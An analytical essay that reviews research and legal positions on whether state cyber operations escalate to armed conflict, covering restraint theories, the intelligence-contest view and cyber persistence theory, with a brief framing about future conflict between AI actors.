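# Do cyber operations lead to armed conflict? The evidence, and what it implies for conflict between AI actors

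## What counts as a cyber operation, an armed response and escalation

A cyber operation is an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a rival's systems. States have carried out cyber operations against one another for about three decades, and officials and scholars have argued for most of that time over whether one could start a war. In 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, warned of a possible "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Watcharaporn (2026) argues in *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* that this and several other war analogies are misleading. States have very rarely answered a cyberattack with armed force (also called "kinetic force"), meaning physical military violence such as bombing, shelling or raids. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the restraint will last. The same question now arises for AI systems and for states that rely on them, because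 they might one day fight each other through networks alone.

Much of the disagreement turns on words. People who call cyber operations "escalatory" and people who deny it are often talking about different things.

### What cyber operations are for

Most recorded cyber operations between rival states are espionage. Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and colleagues collected 433 such incidents from 2000 to 2020. They report in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* that 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions and 10.7% were more serious attacks that they class as degradation.

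Cyber espionage copies data without removing it, so the victim loses only the data's secrecy. EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, includes this point in its definition of data theft. In 2008, for instance, Chinese intruders, and possibly Russian ones, got into the networks of both US presidential campaigns and apparently only read what they found. Disruption takes a service out of action for a time. In the standard example, Estonia in 2007, attackers working mostly from Russian territory flooded websites with junk traffic until the sites stopped responding. The sites came back when the flood ended. Degradation does lasting damage to data or machines. NotPetya, destructive code that Russian hackers released in 2017, reportedly cost its victims more than $10 billion.

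The line between disruption and degradation is less clear than the percentages suggest, and not everyone draws it in the same place. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) reserves "sabotage" for intentional, irreparable destruction, so an attack that blacked out a city for one winter night but left the equipment intact would not count. Because these categories describe damage to machines, they are a poor guide to the effects on people who depended on those machines.

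### Why access comes first

A cyber force, unlike an air force, usually has to get inside its target before it can attack. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham explain why in a chapter of Chesney, Shires and Smeets's *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023). Attackers who want to shut down a power company's control room first need a way in. They then have to do the slow work of learning how the network is laid out, which machines control what, where the weaknesses are, and how to keep their access. Only then can they prepare code that will have the effect they want, and both the access and the code are often specific to that one network. North Korean hackers spent months inside Sony Pictures' systems before attacking the company, and Iranian hackers did the same at the oil company Saudi Aramco before their 2012 attack.

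Flooding a website from outside needs no such preparation, which is why it is easy to do and also why it achieves little.

Military planners call the preparatory work "operational preparation of the environment". To the victim, it looks almost exactly like spying. An intruder who can read the files on a server may also be able to delete them, whereas a satellite that photographs an airfield cannot bomb it. Buchanan and Cunningham examine the signs that might distinguish spying from preparation for an attack and find none reliable. A burst of communication between the implanted code and its owner could mean that an attack is near, or it could be routine collection. The choice of target is a better hint, since the systems that run pumps and generators hold few secrets worth stealing, but even this fails in some cases. An intruder's purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the operation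 behind the first blackout that Russian hackers caused in Ukraine began as espionage and became an attack later. Finding an intruder therefore tells a defender very little about what the access is for.

### The threshold of armed conflict

The threshold of armed conflict is the level of harm above which states treat an act as war, or as grounds for armed self-defence. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the "most grave" uses of force amount to armed attacks. A state that has suffered something less can protest, impose sanctions or take other non-forcible measures, but it may not respond with force, whether conventional or cyber (O'Meara, 2025, *Exploring the Necessity and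 Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*). The United States disagrees and holds that any illegal use of force justifies forcible self-defence. *Self-defence*, a compilation of national statements published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, describes this position as an outlier.

Lawyers once doubted that the Charter, which dates from 1945, covered computer code. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed the positions that governments have published and found that every state that has addressed the question judges an operation by its consequences, not its means. The usual test is "scale and effects", which compares the amount and kind of harm with what conventional weapons do. The United States treats a cyberattack as a use of force if it does the sort of physical damage that a bomb or a missile would. Israel's example is a hack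 of a railway network intended to make trains collide, and Poland's is permanent and significant damage to a power plant. The 55 members of the African Union also compare cyber operations with conventional violence, case by case.

Operations that cause severe harm without physical damage are harder to classify. Legal experts have drawn up a list of factors for these cases, including how quickly the harm arrives, how directly it follows from the operation, how deeply the attacker intruded and whether the operation has a military character. Severity is the only factor that can decide the matter by itself. Schmitt and Pakkam think states would be unlikely to call a temporary denial of service a use of force, but might well apply the term to an attack that crippled a national economy. Few governments have taken a firm position on purely economic harm. Finland says the question needs more thought.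 The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out treating such harm as a use of force, and Norway says digital sabotage of a country's banking system may qualify. France goes furthest and would consider "considerable physical or economic damage" enough for an armed attack.

Once a state has suffered an armed attack, any force it uses in response must also be necessary and proportionate. If a software patch or a firewall would reliably stop the attack, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Neither requirement limits the victim to a cyber response. Estonia, France and Germany all state that they could answer a cyber armed attack by conventional means, so the law as they read it would not confine such a conflict to computer networks.

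Governments have responded to cyber operations much more mildly than they say they may. France noted in its 2019 position that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack. In 2022, after destructive Iranian operations against it, Albania considered invoking Article 5, the NATO treaty's pledge that members will help one another if attacked, but banned Iranian diplomats instead. In July 2026 several European governments accused Russia of a campaign against at least ten countries, including sabotage of Polish railway infrastructure. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's cyber activities a threat to the security of its members. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*, the practical response was to summon Russian ambassadors, and France also sanctioned nine people and four organisations.

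This record does not establish an exact threshold for an armed attack. Germany says that deciding whether an operation amounts to one is a political judgement within a legal framework. A government that does not want to fight has good reason to describe an operation against it as something less than an armed attack, and it might describe the same damage differently when tensions are higher.

### Escalation in kind, and escalation to armed force

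Escalation is a response more severe than the act that prompted it. Buchanan and Cunningham use Martin Libicki's definition, as do Jason Healey and Robert Jervis. It adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one side considers significant, so a slightly more harmful virus does not count. Healey and Jervis would relax the requirement that each act answer an earlier one, because a rivalry can grow more dangerous over decades without any traceable chain of retaliation. Their point about rivalries is fair, but "intensification" is a clearer name for that gradual change and leaves "escalation" for responses.

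Suppose one state knocks another's banks offline for a day. If the victim responds by wiping the servers of the attacker's national oil company, it has escalated in kind, doing more harm by the same method. If it bombs the building where the hackers work, it has moved from networks to armed force, which is cross-domain escalation. The bombing could do less damage than the wiping if the building is empty and the oil company needs a year to recover. If leaders would still hesitate longer over the bomb, a firebreak separates the two responses. A firebreak is a boundary between kinds of weapon that people are reluctant to cross even when the damage on either side is equal.

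The leader who orders that bombing knows how the other side will take it, so the escalation is deliberate. Escalation is inadvertent when a state deliberately does something that it doesn't consider escalatory but its rival does. Buchanan and Cunningham worry about this in a crisis between the United States and China. A crisis is a short period in which leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a raised chance of war. Because access takes months or years to prepare, each side's intruders would already be in the other's networks when the crisis began, for example with a collision between two military aircraft. Both sides would then search their networks harder than usual, and one of them would find an intruder. Its leaders might correctly recognise preparations for an attack and decide to strike first. They might also decide to strike first because they mistook spying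 for such preparations. An intruder would be most alarming in the networks that control nuclear weapons.

It is uncertain how reliable this scenario is. The chapter bases it on doctrine, official statements and how each country organises its cyber forces, because great powers had not had a military crisis with one another in the two decades before it was written. The chapter also acknowledges that leaders on both sides might ignore the danger.

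### Four claims about restraint, and two kinds of containment

The claim that cyber operations "don't escalate" can mean at least four things: that they rarely cause war, that they rarely provoke armed retaliation, that they calm crises, or that they do little harm. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

A single airstrike in reply to a hack would be armed retaliation but not a war. Force can also follow a cyber operation without being a reply to it. In 2007 Israeli operators fed Syrian air-defence radars a false picture of clear skies so that Israeli aircraft could carry out a raid, a case that Watcharaporn uses to argue that cyber operations work best in support of other weapons. A researcher who counted only the responses of hacked states would not record this raid. A low count of armed replies is therefore good evidence that hacked states rarely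 retaliate with force, but weaker evidence that cyber operations rarely help bring about fighting.

The claim that cyber operations calm crises is harder to support than either of the other claims, because it requires some reason to think that leaders would have used force if they had lacked a cyber option. An absence of retaliation is not enough, since it would be just as consistent with cyber operations having no effect. Supporters often cite June 2019, when President Trump called off an airstrike on Iran and allowed a cyber operation to go ahead. The cyber operation may have replaced the airstrike, but Trump reportedly cancelled the strike for fear of casualties, and might have done so without a cyber option.

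Maness and colleagues graded the harm from each incident on a ten-point scale, on which ten means massive loss of life. A few incidents reached five or six, and none went higher. Two explanations fit the lack of armed retaliation. States may have held back because the attacks were fairly mild, in which case a severe one would end the restraint. Or they may see networks as a separate arena with its own rules, in which case restraint might survive a severe attack. We can't tell which is right from a record that contains no attack from the top of the scale. An incident that scores six or below can still do serious damage. The losses from NotPetya, for example, would have counted as a major disaster if a storm had caused them.

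"Contained" also needs care, because it can mean either that a conflict stays within computer networks, without armed force, or that its harm stays limited. In 2017 WannaCry, malicious code from North Korea, disrupted hospitals and other health services across the United Kingdom. Russian hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter. These operations were contained in the first sense, since the attackers used only code, but not in the second sense for patients whose treatment was delayed or households left without heating.

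Lesser versions of this have become common. InternetUA's *Хакери, пов’язані з Росією, розгорнули кампанію атак на критичну інфраструктуру країн НАТО* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports network attacks on targets such as waterworks, food producers and energy companies in about two dozen countries, most of them NATO members. A growing number of these attacks damage equipment or interrupt production, and many of the suspected attackers are pro-Russian volunteers with modest skills. Much worse attacks are conceivable. Watcharaporn discusses an objection from the scholars John Stone and Herbert Lin, who point out that code could open a dam's floodgates or switch off a hospital's life-support machines. An exchange of such attacks could kill many people even if both sides used only cyber operations.

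## The view that cyber operations keep rivals away from force

The most optimistic account of this record, shared by two groups of researchers, is that cyber operations seldom push rivals towards war and may sometimes help them avoid one. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness base this view mainly on incident data and crisis experiments. Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who both served in the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, argue mainly from what it takes to plan and carry out an attack.

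### The predictions of catastrophe

They are arguing against a long series of official and academic warnings. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, gave the best-known one in an October 2012 speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*. Security Affairs' *Secretary of Defense Panetta on U.S. cyber capabilities* quotes him warning that attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or black out large parts of the country. His worst case was several such attacks at once, combined with a physical assault. In 2017 senior US intelligence and military leaders told Congress that cyber weapons could give both sides in a crisis a reason to strike first. President Biden said in 2021 that if the United States ended up in a "real shooting war with a major power", a cyber breach would be the likely cause.

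*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, collects the reasons scholars gave for fearing escalation. Martin Libicki expected crises in cyberspace to be harder to manage because the two sides would disagree about which acts crossed a critical line and outsiders would join in. Jason Healey thought a state that displayed its cyber weapons to deter a rival might frighten the rival into overreacting. Nadiya Kostyuk and colleagues imagined a long cyberattack on food supplies that killed as many people as a small nuclear strike.

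What the pessimists predicted has not happened, and the Lonergans think the pessimists should explain why. The hardest case for them to explain is NotPetya, since a longstanding adversary inflicted the damage on some of the most powerful states in the world. Seven governments jointly blamed Russia in February 2018, and a White House official promised consequences. The only visible ones were sanctions on a limited number of individuals, which also punished Russia for other operations. Covert retaliation may have followed, but if so it had no noticeable effect on relations.

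The Lonergans also define escalation narrowly, counting only what makes war more likely or an existing war more severe. By that definition, two rivals could deface each other's websites for ten years without escalating.

### Four obstacles to escalation

The Lonergans' theory rests on four features of cyber operations. Other military tools share some of them, but few have all four.

A strong cyberattack needs access and preparation, and a government in a crisis may have neither for the targets it wants to hit. In autumn 2018 US Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran social media campaigns to influence American politics. It apparently left alone the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency and a much bigger target. Borghard (2019), in *What a U.S. Operation Against Russian Trolls Predicts About Escalation in Cyberspace*, suggests that the company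 may have been easier to get into, reportedly through an employee's iPhone. (Borghard is Erica Lonergan's earlier surname.) States in this position have to "hit what [they] can get", and a crisis makes attacking harder because the target is looking harder for intruders. Buchanan and Cunningham worried that the same search could turn up an intruder at the worst possible moment. A crisis could therefore make attacks harder to carry out and also make false alarms more common.

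If the need to gain access to targets is what restrains states, their cyber replies during a crisis should come late or hit less important targets. The most damaging attacks should follow months of preparation and have little connection to the latest provocation. Repeated quick and severe replies would count against the theory.

Even a successful cyberattack usually does limited, temporary harm, because defenders patch the hole, restore their data or find a way around the problem. Erica Lonergan points out in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* that even the costliest cyberattacks do not kill anyone directly. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan 2022) adds that disrupting hospitals and companies in peacetime is much easier than hitting targets that would decide a battle or a crisis. A government that has lost some computers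 for a week has little reason to go to war. If this explanation is right, governments would respond more severely to more harmful attacks, and would stop holding back if a cyberattack killed as many people as a bombing raid. NotPetya is hard to explain this way, because it was very costly and governments still held back. Perhaps governments weigh money and lives very differently, or perhaps something besides limited harm restrained them.

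The Lonergans think secrecy more often gives leaders room not to respond than leads a victim to blame the wrong country, a danger pessimists usually cite. If television shows an air base being bombed, the president has to explain any failure to hit back. If the base's servers fail instead, the president can call it a technical fault or say nothing. So a public attack that the attacker boasts about should draw a harsher response than a quiet one that does equal damage.

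Two contributors to Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a collection of expert views, give reasons to doubt that secrecy helps prevent conflict. Justin Key Canfil notes that victims increasingly name their attackers and often treat suspicion as enough evidence. But a leader who wants to avoid a fight can still use the attacker's secrecy as an excuse, even when they know who did it, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Simon Handler raises one that is harder to answer, about states that attack through proxies. A state that is confident it can deny its attacks may launch more of them, so secrecy could make attacks more frequent even if it makes each one less provocative.

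Finally, an attack tends to end the spying that made it possible, because once machines start failing, defenders look for the way in and close it. Borghard's alternative explanation for the 2018 operation is that American spies were already inside the GRU's networks and preferred to keep collecting intelligence. States can therefore be expected to attack through the access they value least and keep the best for espionage. But this restraint depends on the attacker expecting to keep the access. If defenders are about to find it, or a war is about to cut it off, holding back won't preserve it. The restraint should therefore be weakest just as a crisis is turning into a war.

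In the chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), the Lonergans checked their expectations against US dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They found little sign that spying campaigns had caused escalation. The United States used cyber operations more readily against Iran and North Korea, its weaker rivals, but never in a way they considered escalatory. However, all four pairings include the United States, and three are between nuclear powers, so fear of nuclear war could explain some of the lack of escalation.

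### When the Lonergans do expect escalation

The Lonergans make an exception for operations against the computers that other weapons depend on. Fighter jets and the systems that control nuclear forces rely on digital equipment. An intrusion there might do only minor, temporary damage and still convince a government that its aircraft or missiles would not work when it needed them. The government might then use them while it still could, even if the attacker never intended that result.

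The Lonergans think this is more likely once a war has begun, when threats to key weapons matter most. Even then, they expect a cyber operation to be less dangerous than an equivalent threat by other means. They present the wartime part of their theory as a hypothesis, since the great majority of known cyber operations took place short of war. They also warn governments not to assume that any target is safe to attack because there has been little escalation so far.

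### Off-ramps and partial substitutes

*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes cyber operations as a "valuable escalatory offramp", an option that lets a leader respond in a crisis without using armed force. This is a stronger claim than saying that cyber operations fail to inflame a crisis.

Valeriano and Jensen argue that a provoked leader has to be seen to respond, because doing nothing looks weak, but an airstrike could start a war. A cyber operation shows some willingness to act and run risks, but it is cheap and deniable, so the rival can ignore it without humiliation. They call this a weak, ambiguous signal, and consider the weakness useful because it leaves both sides free to keep bargaining.

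Erica Lonergan has a similar idea, the "accommodative signal", which combines resolve with reassurance. Her example is the US response after Iranian-backed militants killed three US service members in early 2024. The United States bombed Iranian-linked targets in neighbouring countries and reportedly carried out cyber operations against Iranian targets. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, she suggests that the cyber operations let Washington act against Iran itself at less risk than bombing it. Officials gave no details of the operations, so this reading is partly guesswork.

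Valeriano and Jensen borrow the other half of their theory from economics. Two goods are substitutes if one can replace the other, like tea and coffee, and complements if people use them together, like torches and batteries. Cyber operations are a poor substitute for force because their effects are weak, so a leader who wants to put real pressure on a rival should combine them with sanctions, threats or troop movements. A leader who mainly wants to avoid a war can use a cyber operation instead of a military strike. Valeriano and Jensen expect this substitution most often when the rival shows no sign of using cyber operations itself, because the attacker then expects to lose less by revealing its tools and access.

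In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen give the example of a Turkish F-16 that shot down a Russian warplane. A wave of junk traffic then hit Turkish state-owned banks and government websites, which they consider much better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases. They are right, but the example shows a cyber operation keeping a rival away from force only if Russia would otherwise have fired the missiles, which they do not show. The airstrike on Iran that Trump cancelled in 2019 raises the same difficulty.

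A fair test would compare crises in which leaders had cyber options with similar crises in which they did not. If the off-ramp theory is right, the first group should end in force less often. In Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, Valeriano and Jensen describe an early survey that presented a crisis to about 3,000 Americans, Russians and Israelis and offered half of them cyber options. About half of the people with cyber options chose to de-escalate, but so did a similar proportion of those without them. This is evidence that cyber options do not escalate a crisis, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that they calm one. A later crisis exercise with 400 people gave that claim more support. The theory also depends on the other side recognising a cyber operation as restraint, and the article leaves open whether it would.

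The two groups of optimists disagree about what would happen if the United States became more aggressive. In 2018 Cyber Command announced a strategy of "persistent action", which included disrupting rivals' operations before they reached American networks. Valeriano and Jensen thought this risky because they attributed the earlier calm partly to policy. President Obama's rules had required several agencies to vet offensive operations and had sought to keep the effects nonlethal and limited. Valeriano and Jensen warned that a rival that saw those limits disappear might become frightened and hit back harder. Borghard, writing two months later, attributed the calm to technical obstacles, which would remain under a bolder policy, and concluded that the United States could do more without provoking dangerous escalation.

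### The realist argument and the threatened leader

Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, similarly concludes that fears of cyber competition spiralling into armed conflict are "largely unfounded". In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own safety, its rivals feel less safe and arm in turn, and everyone ends up in more danger. Beckerman uses a different approach, neoclassical realism, which explains states' behaviour first by the pressures of competition between them and then by how domestic politics and leaders' psychology alter their response.

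Beckerman first argues that cyber weapons cannot start an arms race because states cannot build up forces to match a rival's. States respond to a rival's tanks and missiles because they can see them and estimate their number. Nobody can count a rival's cyber weapons, and a software patch can make one useless within minutes. Her conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a government that cannot see what its rival has may assume the worst. Beckerman herself also says that nobody can tell whether these weapons are mainly for attack or defence, and that uncertainty is normally thought to make a security dilemma worse.

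Her argument from psychology is stronger. Governments mostly expect cyberattacks from countries they already regard as enemies, so an attack rarely changes their view of who threatens them. Leaders also tend to start by ruling out any option that could remove them from office, and only then consider the national interest. Starting a war over a hack is politically much riskier for them than responding with a cyber operation.

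Her main example is the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, in which malicious code known as Shamoon wiped the company's computers. By one estimate, normal operations took five months to return. Saudi Arabia had little doubt that Iran was responsible, but it treated the attack as an internal security problem and received Iran's president at a conference that same month. The case is a weaker test of her view than it sounds, because the machines that control oil production were on a separate network and production continued.

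Beckerman makes one exception, based on the same concern for political survival. A ruler may see armed force as his safest choice if he believes that he is about to fall and that a particular rival is deliberately causing it. A cyber operation could put him in that position by turning his supporters against him or draining the bank accounts of the loyalists who keep him in power, even if it broke nothing and came nowhere near the legal threshold of an armed attack. Russia and China have already compared the spread of unflattering news online with cyberattacks on power plants. Beckerman knows of no case in which a state has used force for this reason, so the exception is a prediction. It is useful because the Lonergans' argument would lead us to expect armed retaliation after the most destructive attacks, while Beckerman would also expect it after harmless-looking attacks on insecure rulers.

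### Weak weapons or restrained governments?

All of this is open to the objection that past attacks were simply too mild to fight over.

The Lonergans accept much of this, since weakness is a large part of their explanation, but they reply that the weakness has lasted. They argue that states have used offensive cyber operations since the 1980s, so a tendency to escalate should have appeared by now. With nuclear weapons, people can reasonably argue that the world has just been lucky, because no state has used one in war since 1945. The Lonergans also cite an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, in which Americans were less willing to support armed retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks with comparable effects. That reluctance would be a preference rather than a result of weakness, so it might last even if cyber operations became more powerful.

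The long record is good evidence against the view that an ordinary cyber incident could start a war, but not against the worry that a severe attack could. The Lonergans' argument from secrecy also depends more on cyber operations being weak than it first appears, because a leader can keep quiet about a wiped server but not about a capital city without electricity for a month.

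## The views that see spying or permanent competition rather than war

The optimists compare cyber operations with war to show how far short of it they fall. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Jon Lindsay think spying is the better comparison. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think neither comparison works, because states now compete constantly in networks and can gain or lose real power by doing so. Both schools expect armed retaliation to be rare, but for different reasons, so they disagree about what might end the restraint.

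### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

Rovner set out his criteria for an intelligence contest in a 2019 essay, *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*. Rivals race to collect more and better information and use it to improve their position. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and sabotage each other's capabilities. They also put assets in place so that they can keep collecting intelligence if a war begins.

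The label "intelligence contest" covers Stuxnet, the American and Israeli code that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, because it was sabotage. It also covers Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which undermined an institution. It excludes an attack on a power grid with a public demand attached, which would be coercion, and blinding a radar to let bombers through, which is part of a battle. These exclusions matter because a label that fitted every hostile act would explain nothing. Robert Chesney and Max Smeets edited a book on whether the label fits, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023). Its contributors include Rovner, as well as Fischerkeller and Harknett, who think the label misses too much.

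States have tolerated very damaging espionage without going to war. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy four years later. Britain imprisoned Fuchs, but neither Britain nor the United States attacked the Soviet Union. In 1974 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, resigned after investigators found an East German agent in his office, but West Germany kept up its relations with the East.

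One reason governments rarely respond to spying with force is that they spy too, and treating spying as grounds for force would invite others to use force against them. A government that discovers a spy can also gain more by keeping quiet than by retaliating, because it can watch him to learn what the rival wants to know or feed him false information. And governments often discover spying years later, when a military response would recover nothing.

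The Lonergans make similar points about secrecy, but they rely more on cyber operations being weak. Fuchs's espionage did serious damage. If custom rather than weakness protects spies, states should tolerate even very damaging cyber theft, as long as it looks like spying.

If cyber operations are mainly spying, attackers should also prefer staying hidden to causing spectacular effects, and should mostly target organizations that hold secrets, such as ministries, arms manufacturers and telephone companies. Victims should respond as they do to human spies, by expelling diplomats, prosecuting individuals and spying back.

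Much of the record fits the view that cyber operations are a form of spying. Most of the incidents that Maness and colleagues collected were espionage, and Albania expelled Iranian diplomats, as governments do when they catch a spy ring. NotPetya is harder to explain this way. It was conspicuous and destructive and stole no valuable secrets, so the customs of espionage should have given Russia little protection. Yet the visible punishment went no further than sanctions and, in October 2020, American criminal charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, so something besides those customs must have restrained the victims. Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure are also hard to explain as spying if, as two critics discussed below believe, China wants to threaten that infrastructure credibly, because spies try to stay hidden and a threat works only if the other side knows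 about it.

### Lindsay on deception, and Healey's objection

Lindsay develops the intelligence view furthest in *Age of Deception* (2025). He calls the subject "secret statecraft", the organised use of deception for strategic advantage. An intruder needs a vulnerable institution, meaning a shared system that people trust, and a clandestine organisation skilled enough to exploit it without getting caught. Networks provide far more such systems than existed when secrets were kept in letters and safes. They also give the defender more ways to deceive the intruder, so Lindsay sees no general advantage for attackers.

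Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, finds Lindsay most convincing on Stuxnet. *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (Healey, 2026) summarises Lindsay's argument that sabotage gave the United States an option between war and doing nothing, which it used to dissuade Israel from starting a preventive war and to encourage Iran to negotiate. Lindsay had earlier described Stuxnet as cyberwarfare but now thinks secret statecraft explains it better. The case also supports the off-ramp theory, and more directly than Trump's cancelled airstrike does, because Israel, a US ally, was seriously considering an attack. That support still depends on a judgement about what Israel would have done without the sabotage.

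Healey mainly objects that Lindsay generalises about all of cybersecurity from four unusual cases: Stuxnet, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, and Chinese cyber power. Healey counts these as only "one full (Stuxnet) and two half cases", because Bletchley came before the internet, the election case is partly about disinformation, and the Chinese case is partly about controlling information at home. The remaining three all involve elite intelligence services. He compares relying on Stuxnet to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce.

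Most attackers rely on volume. Databases recorded more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 2025. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, extorted $602 million from over 1,800 victims in 2021. Lindsay argues that such conspicuous attacks make later ones harder, but by Healey's figures the gangs took $1.1 billion the following year. Cryptocurrency made ransoms easy to collect, and a flaw shared by thousands of organisations lets an attacker hit whichever of them will pay. These two conditions explain more of the gangs' success than deception does.

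Many of these examples involve criminals or teenagers, so they tell us little about how governments treat one another. Lindsay could be wrong about ransomware and still be right about why Stuxnet didn't start a war. Healey does have one example of a crime that affected relations between governments. After a criminal gang attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, President Biden made ransomware a central topic of his summit with Vladimir Putin.

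His point about shared flaws matters more for the question of war. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network has a reason to leave its computers running, but someone who releases self-spreading code has no hidden presence to protect. One such program, Sobig, caused perhaps $37 billion in damage in the early 2000s, and no state was behind it. Healey thinks Lindsay should have used the distinction in Daniel Moore's *Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022) between "presence-based" operations, which depend on staying inside a network, and "event-based" attacks, which resemble firing a weapon. The intelligence view gives good reasons to expect restraint in presence-based operations, but far fewer to expect it in event-based attacks.

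Even patient intruders may now have less access to protect. In 2011 defenders took an average of 416 days to discover a breach, according to Healey, while in 2025 they discovered 61.6% of incidents within 30 days. The fastest quarter of attackers also used AI and other automation to cut the time they needed to steal data, from 285 minutes to 72 in a single year. These figures cover ordinary companies and criminals more than ministries and spies. But if state intruders also come to expect eviction within weeks, they will have less reason to hold back to preserve their access.

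Lindsay doubts that AI will change any of this, because technology didn't create the patterns of deception. Healey replies that AI is already changing how quickly attackers find flaws, whatever its effect on deception. He says the time between the first report of a flaw and its first exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. Organisations still take 243 days on average to install the fix. He accepts that AI could eventually help defenders as much as attackers, or more, but only if defenders act on what it finds.

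### Cyber persistence theory

*Cyber Persistence Theory*, published by Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett in 2022, starts from how networks are built. Fischerkeller is a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Goldman was a strategist at US Cyber Command, and Harknett teaches at the University of Cincinnati. Crashing the whole internet is hard and would gain a state little, but billions of individual addresses are vulnerable, and breaking into them takes few resources. Someone is always able and willing to reach a country's sources of wealth and power, a situation the book calls "constant contact".

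*How strategy must align* (2023), a set of NSI briefing slides on the theory, uses a comparison with the battle of Verdun to explain why defence alone is not enough. At Verdun in 1916 the defender had the advantage, and the attacker's losses eventually ended the offensives. A hacking team expelled from a network, by contrast, loses some code and time, and can try another address the next morning. Each successful defence works only for the moment and leaves the attacker about as capable as before.

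A state therefore has to keep the initiative. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, explains that this means anticipating how others will exploit the state's weaknesses while exploiting theirs. The state succeeds by making gains or by preventing a rival's. The article describes Cyber Command's more active approach from 2018, which worried Valeriano and Jensen, as a move in this direction.

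The typical move is what the book calls a "cyber fait accompli", a limited gain that one side takes at another's expense without asking. *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (Perkovich, 2022) lists examples from the book, including China's theft of aircraft designs, North Korea's cryptocurrency heists and the destruction of the Iranian centrifuges. The victim fixes the vulnerability and may improve its own ability to break into others' systems, and the cycle continues. On this view, cyber warfare should be rare because war is a far more expensive and dangerous way to pursue the same gains.

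They also think rivals develop limits without negotiating them. Their term "agreed competition" draws on "agreed battle", Herman Kahn's name for the understandings the United States and the Soviet Union reached during the Cold War. An article in Lawfare describes the present understanding as one in which rivals compete but, with very few exceptions, avoid cyber operations that resemble armed conflict.

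Suppose one state steals designs from another's arms manufacturers every month. The victim throws the intruders out, they come back, and nothing else happens. Then the intruders break into a dam's control system, and the victim destroys the servers they work from. If the intruders go back to stealing designs and stay out of dams, the two governments have settled on a limit without discussing it.

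A victim that stays silent may have accepted the theft, but it may also have missed it or be preparing a response. The *Lawfare* article says the United States mostly learned of its rivals' campaigns through "passive discovery", after the campaigns had harmed its interests. A rival that met no resistance in those years could reasonably have concluded that the United States didn't mind.

The proposed remedy is partly legal. The United States would declare which systems are off limits under international law, then answer violations with cyber operations that reinforce the declaration. Perkovich accepts most of the underlying account of how networks shape competition but doubts this advice. He argues that Russia, Iran and North Korea get money, secrets and political influence from hacking that they can't get in other ways, and that the proposal gives them no strong reason to stop. It also doesn't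 describe the operations the United States would use, so other countries can't easily tell a lawful American response from the hacking it is supposed to punish. He thinks tacit bargaining will be necessary because so much happens in secret, but that it will be too ambiguous unless leaders also talk to each other.

Another problem is reciprocity. In *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*, Lin (2021) observed that the United States had not yet reconciled Cyber Command's 2018 strategy with a willingness to accept similar Chinese efforts. If the United States would regard China's version of persistent engagement as aggression, the two countries haven't agreed to treat such operations as competition.

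### Whether hacking can shift power

The two schools disagree most about the cumulative effect of cyber operations. On the intelligence view, these operations help states at the margins, as spying always has. They may improve a decision or delay a weapon, but they seldom change the balance of power. Persistence theorists think many small gains, none worth going to war over, can together change it. *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) said that the United States was already losing relative advantage and needed to halt and then reverse the loss.

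It is hard to say which view is right. North Korea's thefts are the clearest case for the persistence view, because a poor state under sanctions can use stolen money immediately. Stolen aircraft designs are harder to value, because the thief still needs engineers and factories to use them, and a country rich enough to have those was probably growing stronger anyway. Fuchs complicates the intelligence view. Historians generally think he saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, so old-fashioned spying could also affect the balance of power, although such important thefts were very rare.

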